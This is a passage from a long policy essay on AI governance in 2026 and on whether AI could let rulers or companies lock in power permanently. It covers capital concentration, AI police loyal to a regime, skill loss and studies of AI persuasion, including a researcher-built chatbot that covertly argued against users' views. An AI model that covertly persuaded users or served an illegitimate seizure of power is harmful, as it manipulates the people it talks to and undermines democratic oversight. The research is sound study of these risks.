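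The European Union can do more. Its AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce serious risks. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine them up to 3 percent of their annual worldwide revenue, or about $2 billion for Anthropic at its current rate of sales. The Commission can also order a company to withdraw a model from the European market.

| | Binding? | Who checks the company? | Does it limit speed? |
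| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| White House Accord | No | Auditors who report to its board | No |
| Warner's bill | If passed | A federal board, before release | Releases only |
| Anthropic's draft | If passed | Unlicensed evaluators | Only if a court finds imminent danger |
| Amodei's five principles | If passed | Embedded evaluators | Yes |
| California's SB 53 | Yes | The state, mostly through the company's own reports | No |
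| EU AI Act | Yes | The European Commission | No, but it can remove a model from the market |

Governments have also delayed some of their rules. Colorado postponed a law against discrimination by automated systems, which was due to take effect in February 2026. In May, EU negotiators agreed to postpone the AI Act's rules for high-risk uses from August 2026 to December 2027 or later. Those uses include software that selects job applicants or monitors staff, so the delay would affect the part of the law that protects workers most directly.

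### Money in the 2026 elections

MAGA Inc., a political committee that supports Trump, received some of its largest individual donations of 2025 from people who run or invest in AI companies. Brockman and his wife Anna together gave $25 million. Nine months into 2026, Brockman stood behind Trump at the White House as one of the accord's signatories.

The donations may have bought influence, or the executives may have been rewarding a president who already agreed with them. Trump had opposed AI regulation before the donations, and he removed his predecessor's AI rules within days of taking office in January 2025.

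Brockman and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz also backed Leading the Future, a political group that started in August 2025 with more than $100 million to support candidates who favour light regulation. In February 2026, Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which supports candidates who want more regulation.

Political groups like to back candidates who are likely to win anyway, so the number of winners they backed is a poor measure of what this money achieved. Money can also influence legislation without changing an election result. For example, a legislator may decide not to sponsor a bill if she knows that a $100 million fund might finance her next opponent. Researchers could learn more by checking whether politicians changed their votes or withdrew bills after the groups started spending.

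### Does China rule out slowing down?

Cruz describes AI development as an economic and ideological race with China, and Trump fears that a slowdown would give China the advantage. Their argument depends on the assumptions that China would keep going if the United States slowed down, that it would catch up, and that a Chinese lead would be worse than the dangers of going fast.

How soon China would catch up depends on how much the United States slows. Epoch AI estimates that Chinese models are seven months behind on average. At that gap, China would catch up in seven months if American companies stopped completely, but would need nearly three years if they slowed to 80 percent of their current speed and Chinese companies didn't slow. The lead would last longer if Chinese progress depends partly on copying American models. Giving up the lead would be more dangerous if recursive self-improvement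 made each month of it a larger advantage.

The China argument is therefore much stronger against a long halt than against a modest slowdown. Amodei wants to combine pacing with continued export controls on advanced chips, which would slow China too. A treaty would remove the problem if each side could verify what the other was doing, which Amodei admits would be difficult.

The United States has accepted some international cooperation on AI and refused other forms of it. In February, the Trump administration rejected global governance of AI, according to the White House's *U.S. Promotes AI Adoption, Sovereignty, and Exports at India AI Impact Summit* (2026). After China's president, Xi Jinping, visited Washington in September, the White House announced steps towards a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. Trump then turned down calls to work with China on AI safety, according to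 The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026).

China's economic planning agency said in early November that the country would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards for every stage of an AI system's life, the Chinese outlet ifeng reported. That month the Communist Party journal *Qiushi* published an essay warning that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival. Both are signs that Chinese leaders take the danger seriously, but neither is an offer to slow down. China could regulate what its companies release while still trying to catch up.

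Britain wants an international agreement but has no frontier AI developer to slow down. On November 30, Prime Minister Andy Burnham called for nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI, and he plans to use Britain's G20 presidency in 2027 to seek a "Manchester Compact". A parliamentary committee had asked for a British AI bill in September, but Burnham indicated that international principles should come first. If every government waits for an international agreement before acting at home, rivalry can delay rules even in countries that want them.

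### Who writes the rules?

People who believe the companies have taken over can cite a safety accord in which the companies promise to supervise themselves, a bill that one company drafted, and the companies' spending on elections. Johnson called the accord a statement of principles "on behalf of the industry".

Some AI companies have asked for rules that the federal government refused to make. PBS News' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026) describes how their warnings met political resistance in Washington. If the companies controlled the government, they would have little need to ask it for rules. They may prefer mild federal rules to strict state ones, and they disagree among themselves, but the refusal to slow down is also Trump's own policy. Americans elected him after he promised to repeal his predecessor's order on AI safety.

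Governments still have great power over AI companies. They issue building permits, control chip exports, buy AI for their armies and can ban a model from sale. In early 2026 the US Defense Department labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused to lift its restrictions on using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans and for fully autonomous weapons. The label threatened Anthropic's business with military contractors.

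The episode suggests that states still have power over AI companies, but it is not reassuring about democratic control. The government used its power to make a company remove limits on AI when most citizens wanted firmer control of AI, and state power protects citizens from AI companies only if citizens control how it is used.

Evidence from 2026 suggests that elected governments can still restrain AI companies, but that the American government has mostly chosen not to. Ordinary causes such as campaign money, divided parties and fear of China explain most of this inaction. Most Americans still have jobs, and nothing so far suggests that the government held back because citizens' labour lost its value. If the ordinary causes persist while AI companies grow richer, the companies may become harder to restrain.

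Organised labour has had little part in these decisions. No union leader signed the accord, and its four layers cover hacking and weapons but not jobs. Warner told the Senate that if Congress didn't get safety right, it might miss "all the things about workforce", so even a supporter of regulation put workers' concerns second.

Unions have been more active in the states, with mixed results. In 2025, California's labour federation sponsored a bill to stop employers from relying entirely on software to discipline or dismiss people. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it two weeks after he signed SB 53, which set rules to prevent AI catastrophes. The vetoed bill would have affected far more employers than SB 53.

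The dockworkers did better. In December 2024, a month before they settled their contract, Trump met their leaders and publicly sided with them against automated ports, saying the savings were not worth the harm to workers. He had political reasons to court working-class voters, but the dockworkers could also shut down half the country's seaborne trade, which few other groups of workers can do.

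## Could workers and voters lose power for good?

If American ports replaced their dockworkers with machines, their union could no longer shut down half of the country's seaborne trade. A later government could order the ports to hire people again, but that would mean scrapping expensive cranes and accepting higher shipping prices.

Some changes also get harder to reverse with time. For perhaps 20 years, former dockworkers could train new ones, but after that few people would remember the work. Other changes are impossible to reverse. If a language dies with its last speaker and nobody has recorded it, no government can bring it back. Political power would be lost just as permanently if a ruler had machines that could put down every revolt forever.

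The yearly chance that a country recovers from a loss shows how much these differences matter.

| Chance of recovery each year | Time until half of countries have recovered | Countries that have not recovered after 50 years |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5% | 14 years | 8% |
| 0.5% | 138 years | 78% |
| 5% at first, then a tenth lower each year | Never | 60% |

In the last row, the chance of recovery never reaches zero, yet about 60 percent of countries never recover. A loss can therefore become permanent without any identifiable point of no return if the chance of recovery falls fast enough. A loss that takes 138 years to undo would also be effectively permanent for anyone alive today.

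Most writing on lock-in concerns far longer periods. *What is lock-in*, a survey of definitions, describes the philosopher William MacAskill's example of the Hundred Schools of Thought, a time of rival philosophies in ancient China. The Qin dynasty suppressed the rivals of its official philosophy, but the dynasty fell after 15 years. The Han dynasty later adopted Confucianism, which remained the official doctrine for most of the next 2,000 years. Rulers therefore wanted lock-in long before AI, which matters here only if it gives them better ways to achieve it.

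### Wealth that grows without workers

People who own machines and buildings need workers to use them. Trammell and Patel (2025) explain in *Capital in the 22nd Century* how this limits inequality. A third hammer is of little use to someone with two hands, so as owners accumulate capital, each new machine earns less and wages rise. Robots that could run and build other robots would remove this limit on inequality.

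Suppose every investment then earned 20 percent a year. A rich family's fortune would grow by 16 percent a year if it saved four fifths of its income, while a poorer family's would grow by 4 percent if it saved one fifth. After 30 years, the ratio between the two fortunes would be about 26 times its starting value. The poorer family could not catch up by working, or by founding a company if AI were better at founding them.

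The Gini coefficient measures inequality on a scale from 0, when everyone has the same, to 1, when one person has everything. Trammell and Patel put it at 0.42 for American incomes before redistribution, 0.75 for wealth and over 0.9 for shares in public companies. They think the figure for income could reach 0.95 if nearly all income came from capital. The highest income Gini on record for any country is 0.63, in South Africa in 2014.

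Albrecht (2026), in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, replies that owners' share of income can rise a long way and then level off, perhaps at 70 percent. Workers' share falls to zero only if machines can replace people perfectly at everything, or if capital keeps growing without limit. Fast progress also makes existing machines obsolete, so owners must spend more to replace them. Bond and Kremens (2023), in *Income and inequality under asymptotically full automation*, likewise find that even if machines eventually do every task, all income goes to owners only under a particular condition.

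Albrecht's objection weakens the economic forecast more than the political worry. Owners who received 70 percent of national income could still outspend everyone else on lobbying and elections. But a legislature could tax even enormous fortunes as long as officials were willing to collect the money. Compounding wealth makes a loss of power harder to reverse each year, but it can't make the loss permanent without some other mechanism.

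### Loyal machines and lasting laws

Control over force could provide that help. On October 9, 1989, about 70,000 people marched through Leipzig in East Germany, and thousands of armed police and soldiers did not shoot. The Berlin Wall opened a month later. Kulveit and colleagues point out that a government cannot do too much harm to the people from whom it recruits its police. Replacing police with machines would remove that limit, because machines would have no relatives among the protesters.

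Human loyalty also wavers, and rulers die. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) argues that a regime could secure permanent loyalty much more easily from AI supporters than from human ones. It also suggests that AI could help people make binding commitments that last indefinitely. Foreign rivals have brought down many regimes, but a coalition much stronger than the rest of the world combined would have no such rivals.

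All of this is a forecast. No state has an army or police force that could work without people, and today's drones still depend on human mechanics, suppliers and programmers. The best evidence that AI can help rulers stay in power comes from research on facial recognition in China, where the software assists human police.

There is much better evidence that people with political influence can use it to keep that influence. Poland's Law and Justice party took power in 2015, filled the constitutional court with loyalists and lost the 2023 election. *The Myth of Democratic Resilience* (Bianchi, Cheeseman and Cyr, 2025) describes how the court then obstructed the new government's attempt to make state media independent. In Sri Lanka, President Maithripala Sirisena promised in 2015 to limit presidential power, but his predecessor's loyalists still filled many of the institutions he wanted to reform.

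An AI company could gain lasting influence in similar ways, for instance by helping to choose its own regulators. The proposed moratorium on state AI laws would have kept states from regulating AI through several elections, but the Senate overwhelmingly rejected it, which suggests that the industry is still far from being able to protect its own influence.

### Skills that nobody practises

A government that wanted to stop relying on AI would need people who could do the work instead. Suppose a tax office hands its audits to AI, and each year 4 percent of the remaining people who know how to do them retire. After 17 years, half will be gone and the rest will be out of practice.

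People may stop learning a skill before a machine can replace it, because neither firms nor students want to pay for training that AI may soon make worthless. Kulveit and colleagues call this anticipatory disinvestment. The recent shortfall of young workers in jobs exposed to AI, whatever its cause, could also leave fewer experts in the 2040s.

*The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology* published some early evidence in 2025 that people may lose skills when they rely on AI. Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues studied Polish doctors who had grown used to AI help with colonoscopies. When the doctors worked without it, they found growths in 22 percent of examinations, down from 28 percent before they started using AI. Something else may have caused the drop, and the doctors could presumably regain their skill with practice.

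*Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) makes the stronger claim that once human capacity falls below some threshold, rebuilding it would mean competing for investment with AI systems that already do the work better. This is a conjecture, and nobody has measured where such a threshold lies. Governments can also preserve skills deliberately, just as airline pilots regularly practise emergencies in simulators even though computers do much of the flying.

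### What AI persuasion can do

Rulers or companies might also stay in power by controlling what people believe, and AI is very persuasive in conversation. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) had AI systems and people argue for positions on British policy in text chats that typically lasted 14 minutes. The human side included elite debaters, four of them world champions, who had researched the issues and could win up to £1,000. The debaters moved listeners 8.3 points on a 100-point scale, and AI moved listeners 4.6 points more.

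AI was also more persuasive when real money was at stake. The researchers gave people a £1 bonus and let them donate any part of it to Save the Children. Compared with an unrelated chat, talking to a professional canvasser raised the average donation by 7 pence, and talking to AI raised it by 21 pence.

AI's advantage seems to come from how many facts it can produce. When the researchers made AI write as slowly and briefly as a person, it did no better than debaters they had coached. Accuracy mattered much less, because listeners could hardly tell true claims from false ones. In other experiments with 19,145 participants, *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) found that leading models outperformed standard campaign advertisements.

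But people in these studies had agreed to a conversation about politics. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested whether a chatbot could persuade people during ordinary use. They gave 3,160 American voters four weeks to get used to a chatbot they had built. For the next eight weeks, some participants used a version that covertly argued against their view on universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, whenever the subject came up naturally. Others used an ordinary chatbot, and some of them had one openly persuasive conversation at the end.

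| | Shift in attitudes, in standard deviations | Shift in support for a $1,500 monthly payment |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Eight weeks of covert persuasion | 0.034 | 1 point |
| One open conversation | 0.36 | 21 points |

The 1-point shift is small enough to be due to chance. The covert chatbot had few chances to bring up basic income, and after five weeks only a third of its users had seen it do so. The researchers then added economic news and suggested topics to encourage mentions, but 40 percent of users never saw one. The comparison also somewhat favours the open conversation, because the researchers measured its effect within minutes.

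The effects of AI persuasion fade. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted their listeners again five to ten months later, the effect of AI had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and they could no longer detect any effect of the human persuaders. A regime that relied on AI persuasion would therefore have to keep persuading people, and a rival with an equally good model could argue the other side.

The danger is greater if one company or government controls most of the AI that people use. Hackenburg and colleagues note that a supplier could decide which positions its models will argue for, even if every campaign could buy access. A controlled chatbot could also omit information, such as the place and time of a protest. Neither experiment tested such omissions, or what happens to people who grow up with a single source of information.

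### Losses that people have reversed

In the late nineteenth century, during the Gilded Age, a few American industrialists held enormous economic and political power. Standard Oil refined about 90 percent of the country's oil, state legislatures chose US senators, and in 1895 the Supreme Court struck down the federal income tax. By 1913, all three had changed. Congress banned corporate donations to federal candidates in 1907, and the Supreme Court upheld the break-up of Standard Oil in 1911. In 1913, constitutional amendments allowed a federal income tax and let voters elect senators directly.

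Incomes remained very unequal until the Second World War. The highest-paid tenth of Americans received about 45 percent of income in 1940 and about a third by the end of the war. Their share stayed near that level until the 1970s and has since risen, so gains in equality are not permanent either.

In a 2025 policy brief, V-Dem, a Swedish institute that measures democracy worldwide, counted 99 periods of democratic decline that began in democracies between 1900 and 2023. In 46 percent of them, the country lost its democracy and then regained it. On average, these declines stopped after about four years and began to reverse after about six. No democracy regained its former level after a decline that lasted more than ten years, with the possible exception of Bolivia.

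This looks like the last row of the recovery table, in which the chance of recovery falls with time, but it could also arise because some countries are more likely to recover from the start. Suppose half of declining countries have a 20 percent chance of recovering each year and the other half have a 1 percent chance. The average chance starts at 10.5 percent. After ten years most of the first group have recovered, and the average among the countries left is only 3 percent, although no country's chance has changed. V-Dem's count also covers only recoveries after a short period of autocracy, so it leaves out Chile, which returned to democracy 17 years after its coup, and Czechoslovakia, which did so after four decades of communism.

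Countries that return to democracy can lose it again. Bianchi and colleagues found that before 1994, about 82 percent of these countries kept their restored level of democracy for at least five years. Since then, only Mali and Malawi have done so, and both stopped being democracies in the sixth year. The researchers blame the loyalists left in office and new leaders who keep the excessive powers they inherit.

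### Did recovery depend on workers and soldiers?

If people regained power in the past only because rulers needed their labour, these cases are weak evidence about a future in which rulers do not need it. Whether that was the only reason differs from case to case.

| Recovery | How people achieved it | Did rulers' need for workers or soldiers matter? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reforms after the Gilded Age | Elections, court cases, journalism, pressure from farmers and small firms | Somewhat, through strikes |
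| Mid-century fall in inequality | Wartime taxes, wage controls, unions | A great deal |
| Recent returns to democracy | Courts, elections, broad coalitions, protest | Mostly through soldiers and police who would not defend the ruler |

The middle row is the most worrying. The top American income tax rate rose from 7 percent in 1913 to 77 percent in 1918, and reached 94 percent in 1944. The political scientists Kenneth Scheve and David Stasavage found that countries that raised mass armies in the First World War increased their top rates far more than other countries did. Governments that asked ordinary men to risk their lives found it hard to let the rich keep their profits, but a government that relied on an army of drones would have no such obligation.

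Unions also grew because factories needed their members. In The New Republic's *Who Should Own the Robots?* (2026), Paolo Natali argues that AI may prevent a similar movement by eliminating jobs before workers see themselves as a class. Natali quotes a software engineer who seemed proud to have become "an AI manager".

But people without jobs have organised before. During the Great Depression, a retired doctor named Francis Townsend started a movement of older Americans who wanted a government pension. Its clubs claimed about two million members. They could not strike, but politicians feared their votes, and this pressure helped Congress pass the Social Security Act in 1935.

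Recent democratic recoveries also relied more on votes than on strikes. V-Dem found that fair elections and the bodies that run them played a part in almost half of the recoveries between 2000 and 2023. But elections also depend on people respecting the result. After Brazilians voted President Jair Bolsonaro out in 2022, the commanders of the army and air force testified that they had refused to support a plan to keep him in office.

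A country whose democracy had declined could probably still recover after AI had replaced its office workers, provided it kept elections and human soldiers. Researchers could test this by comparing how often democracy returns in countries that rely on oil revenue and in countries that rely on taxing people's work. If recovery depends on rulers needing people's labour, the oil states should recover much less often, even when their institutions were equally strong before the decline.

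### Reasons to doubt that it would be permanent

A government can tax AI companies or take them over. Trammell and Patel think redistribution could become easier after full automation, because nobody would need high pay as an incentive to work hard. But owners could move their capital abroad faster. If investments earn 5 percent a year and an investor puts all new money into a country with lower taxes, it takes around a decade for that country to have twice as much of the capital. At 100 percent, it takes a year. Only an international agreement could prevent this, and a country that attracted most of the world's capital might become too strong for the others to punish. Taking over the companies would keep the capital in existing data centres from leaving, but it would give the government a large income that did not depend on its citizens.

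Divisions within the elite also help citizens, but only while elections decide who governs. If elections lost that role, rival factions could fight each other with their own machines, without anyone else's help.

Technology also spreads, and a useful open-weight model can give small groups abilities that only states once had. Trammell and Patel suggest that people could keep some power by being able to cause damage, even if they were no longer needed for production. That is a dangerous foundation for democracy, because a government whose citizens could build biological weapons would have a strong reason to watch all of them. Most people would support that surveillance.

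Citizens might instead keep their influence as owners. Many already hold shares through pension funds, but Trammell and Patel report that 42 percent of Americans held no stocks in 2022. Poorer households have about half of their wealth in housing, which Trammell and Patel expect to gain little from automation. Ownership also lasts only as long as courts and police protect it, so it cannot completely replace political power.

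The most general objection is that predictions of permanence have a poor record. The Nazis promised a thousand-year empire that lasted 12 years. In 1989 the political scientist Francis Fukuyama suggested that liberal democracy might be the final form of government, yet at the end of 2025 the world had 92 autocracies and 87 democracies, according to Democracy Without Borders. Cold Takes' *Weak point in "most important century"* supports the idea that AI could make societies stable for billions of years, but calls its own discussion of it "pretty hand-wavy".

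For workers and voters to lose power permanently, AI would have to remove nearly every cause of regime collapse at once. People who expect lock-in can fairly answer that past regimes fell because leaders died, soldiers deserted or foreign armies won, and that AI could remove these causes. But a regime with perfectly loyal police could still lose a war, and even without foreign enemies it could split over who should succeed its leader. Forecasts that lock-in would last billions of years therefore deserve little confidence. A loss of power lasting several generations is much easier to believe, because it requires only that recovery become rare.

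### What would keep recovery possible?

A government could buy shares in AI companies and pay the dividends to citizens. If the companies earned $2 trillion a year, a 20 percent stake would bring in $400 billion, or about $1,500 for each American adult. Since 1982, Alaska has paid its residents a yearly dividend from a public fund built on oil money. But in 2016 the governor cut the payment by about half, and the state's highest court upheld the cut. People who lived on such a dividend would need stronger protection against cuts.

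The income would be harder to take away if citizens owned the shares themselves. Trammell and Patel propose taxing large inheritances and subsidising small ones, perhaps with a payment for every baby. They also propose making it easier for small investors to own shares in fast-growing private firms. Natali wants displaced workers to own the machines that replaced them.

Broad ownership can disappear quickly if people are free to sell. In the early 1990s Russia gave its citizens vouchers for shares in state companies, and many sold them cheaply to the investors who soon controlled much of the economy. Rules against selling would prevent this, but they would also stop people from cashing in their shares in an emergency.

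How a government pays for these shares also matters. Albrecht warns that taxing capital while people still work would reduce investment and lower wages. A government could avoid much of that harm by buying shares gradually at market prices, and by raising taxes on capital only as labour's share of income fell.

Rights are harder to remove when they are written into a constitution. An amendment to the US Constitution needs approval from at least 38 of the 50 states, so 13 states could block the repeal of a citizens' dividend established there. The same rule would let 13 states block a new protection, which is a reason to adopt one before AI companies have more influence. V-Dem names an independent judiciary as a key factor in democratic recoveries, but Poland's experience shows that a captured court can also protect the people who took control of it.

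All of these safeguards depend on officials who will enforce them, so the most important is probably a requirement that people, rather than AI systems, do the work of the police, courts and armed forces. If each participant in an illegal seizure of power independently had a 2 percent chance of exposing it, a plot that needed 100 people would have an 87 percent chance of exposure, compared with 18 percent for one that needed ten. The people in these jobs must also have real authority, because an officer who approves a thousand automated decisions an hour cannot in practice refuse any of them.

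An army that kept people in these roles might lose to one that reacted faster without them. Domestic police don't face this risk because they don't fight other countries' police. A ban on machines that use force against citizens would therefore do little harm to a country's security, and it would protect the kind of refusal that mattered in Leipzig.

### Signs that a loss is becoming irreversible

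Kulveit and colleagues suggest measuring AI's share of the economy, the share of major corporate decisions that AI makes, and the complexity of laws. These measures would track people's loss of influence, but to learn whether people could regain it, observers would need to watch what happens when somebody tries.

| What to watch | Recovery still looks possible | Recovery is becoming unlikely |
| --- | --- | --- |
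| Elections | Winners who promised to restrain AI companies do so | Winners try and repeatedly fail |
| Courts | Governments and companies obey rulings against them | They ignore rulings without consequences |
| Police and armies | Commanders need many people who can refuse | A few people can use force on their own |
| Public services | Staff can run them for a week without AI | They stop, and nobody can train replacements |
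| Public revenue | Most comes from people's pay and spending | Most comes from a few AI companies |
| Large fortunes | New owners regularly overtake old ones | The same families' share grows every decade |
| Information | People can easily switch to a rival AI | One supplier reaches nearly everyone |

A change in one row would be worrying but probably reversible, because people could use the other institutions to correct it. Voters can replace a government that neglects public services, for example. Simultaneous changes in elections, courts and policing would be much more serious, since each is the usual remedy for failures in the others.

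At the end of 2026, the United States still gets most of its public revenue from people's pay and spending, and people still staff its police and army. Its political institutions are a greater concern. V-Dem reports that American democracy is deteriorating at unprecedented speed (*Democratic backsliding reaches western democracies, with U.S. decline "unprecedented"*, University of Gothenburg, 2026). The political scientist Carolina Plescia told Rudolphina, the University of Vienna's magazine, that damaged institutions are much harder to restore. AI's largest effects on work may therefore reach the United States when its democracy is weaker than Norway's was when Norway found oil.
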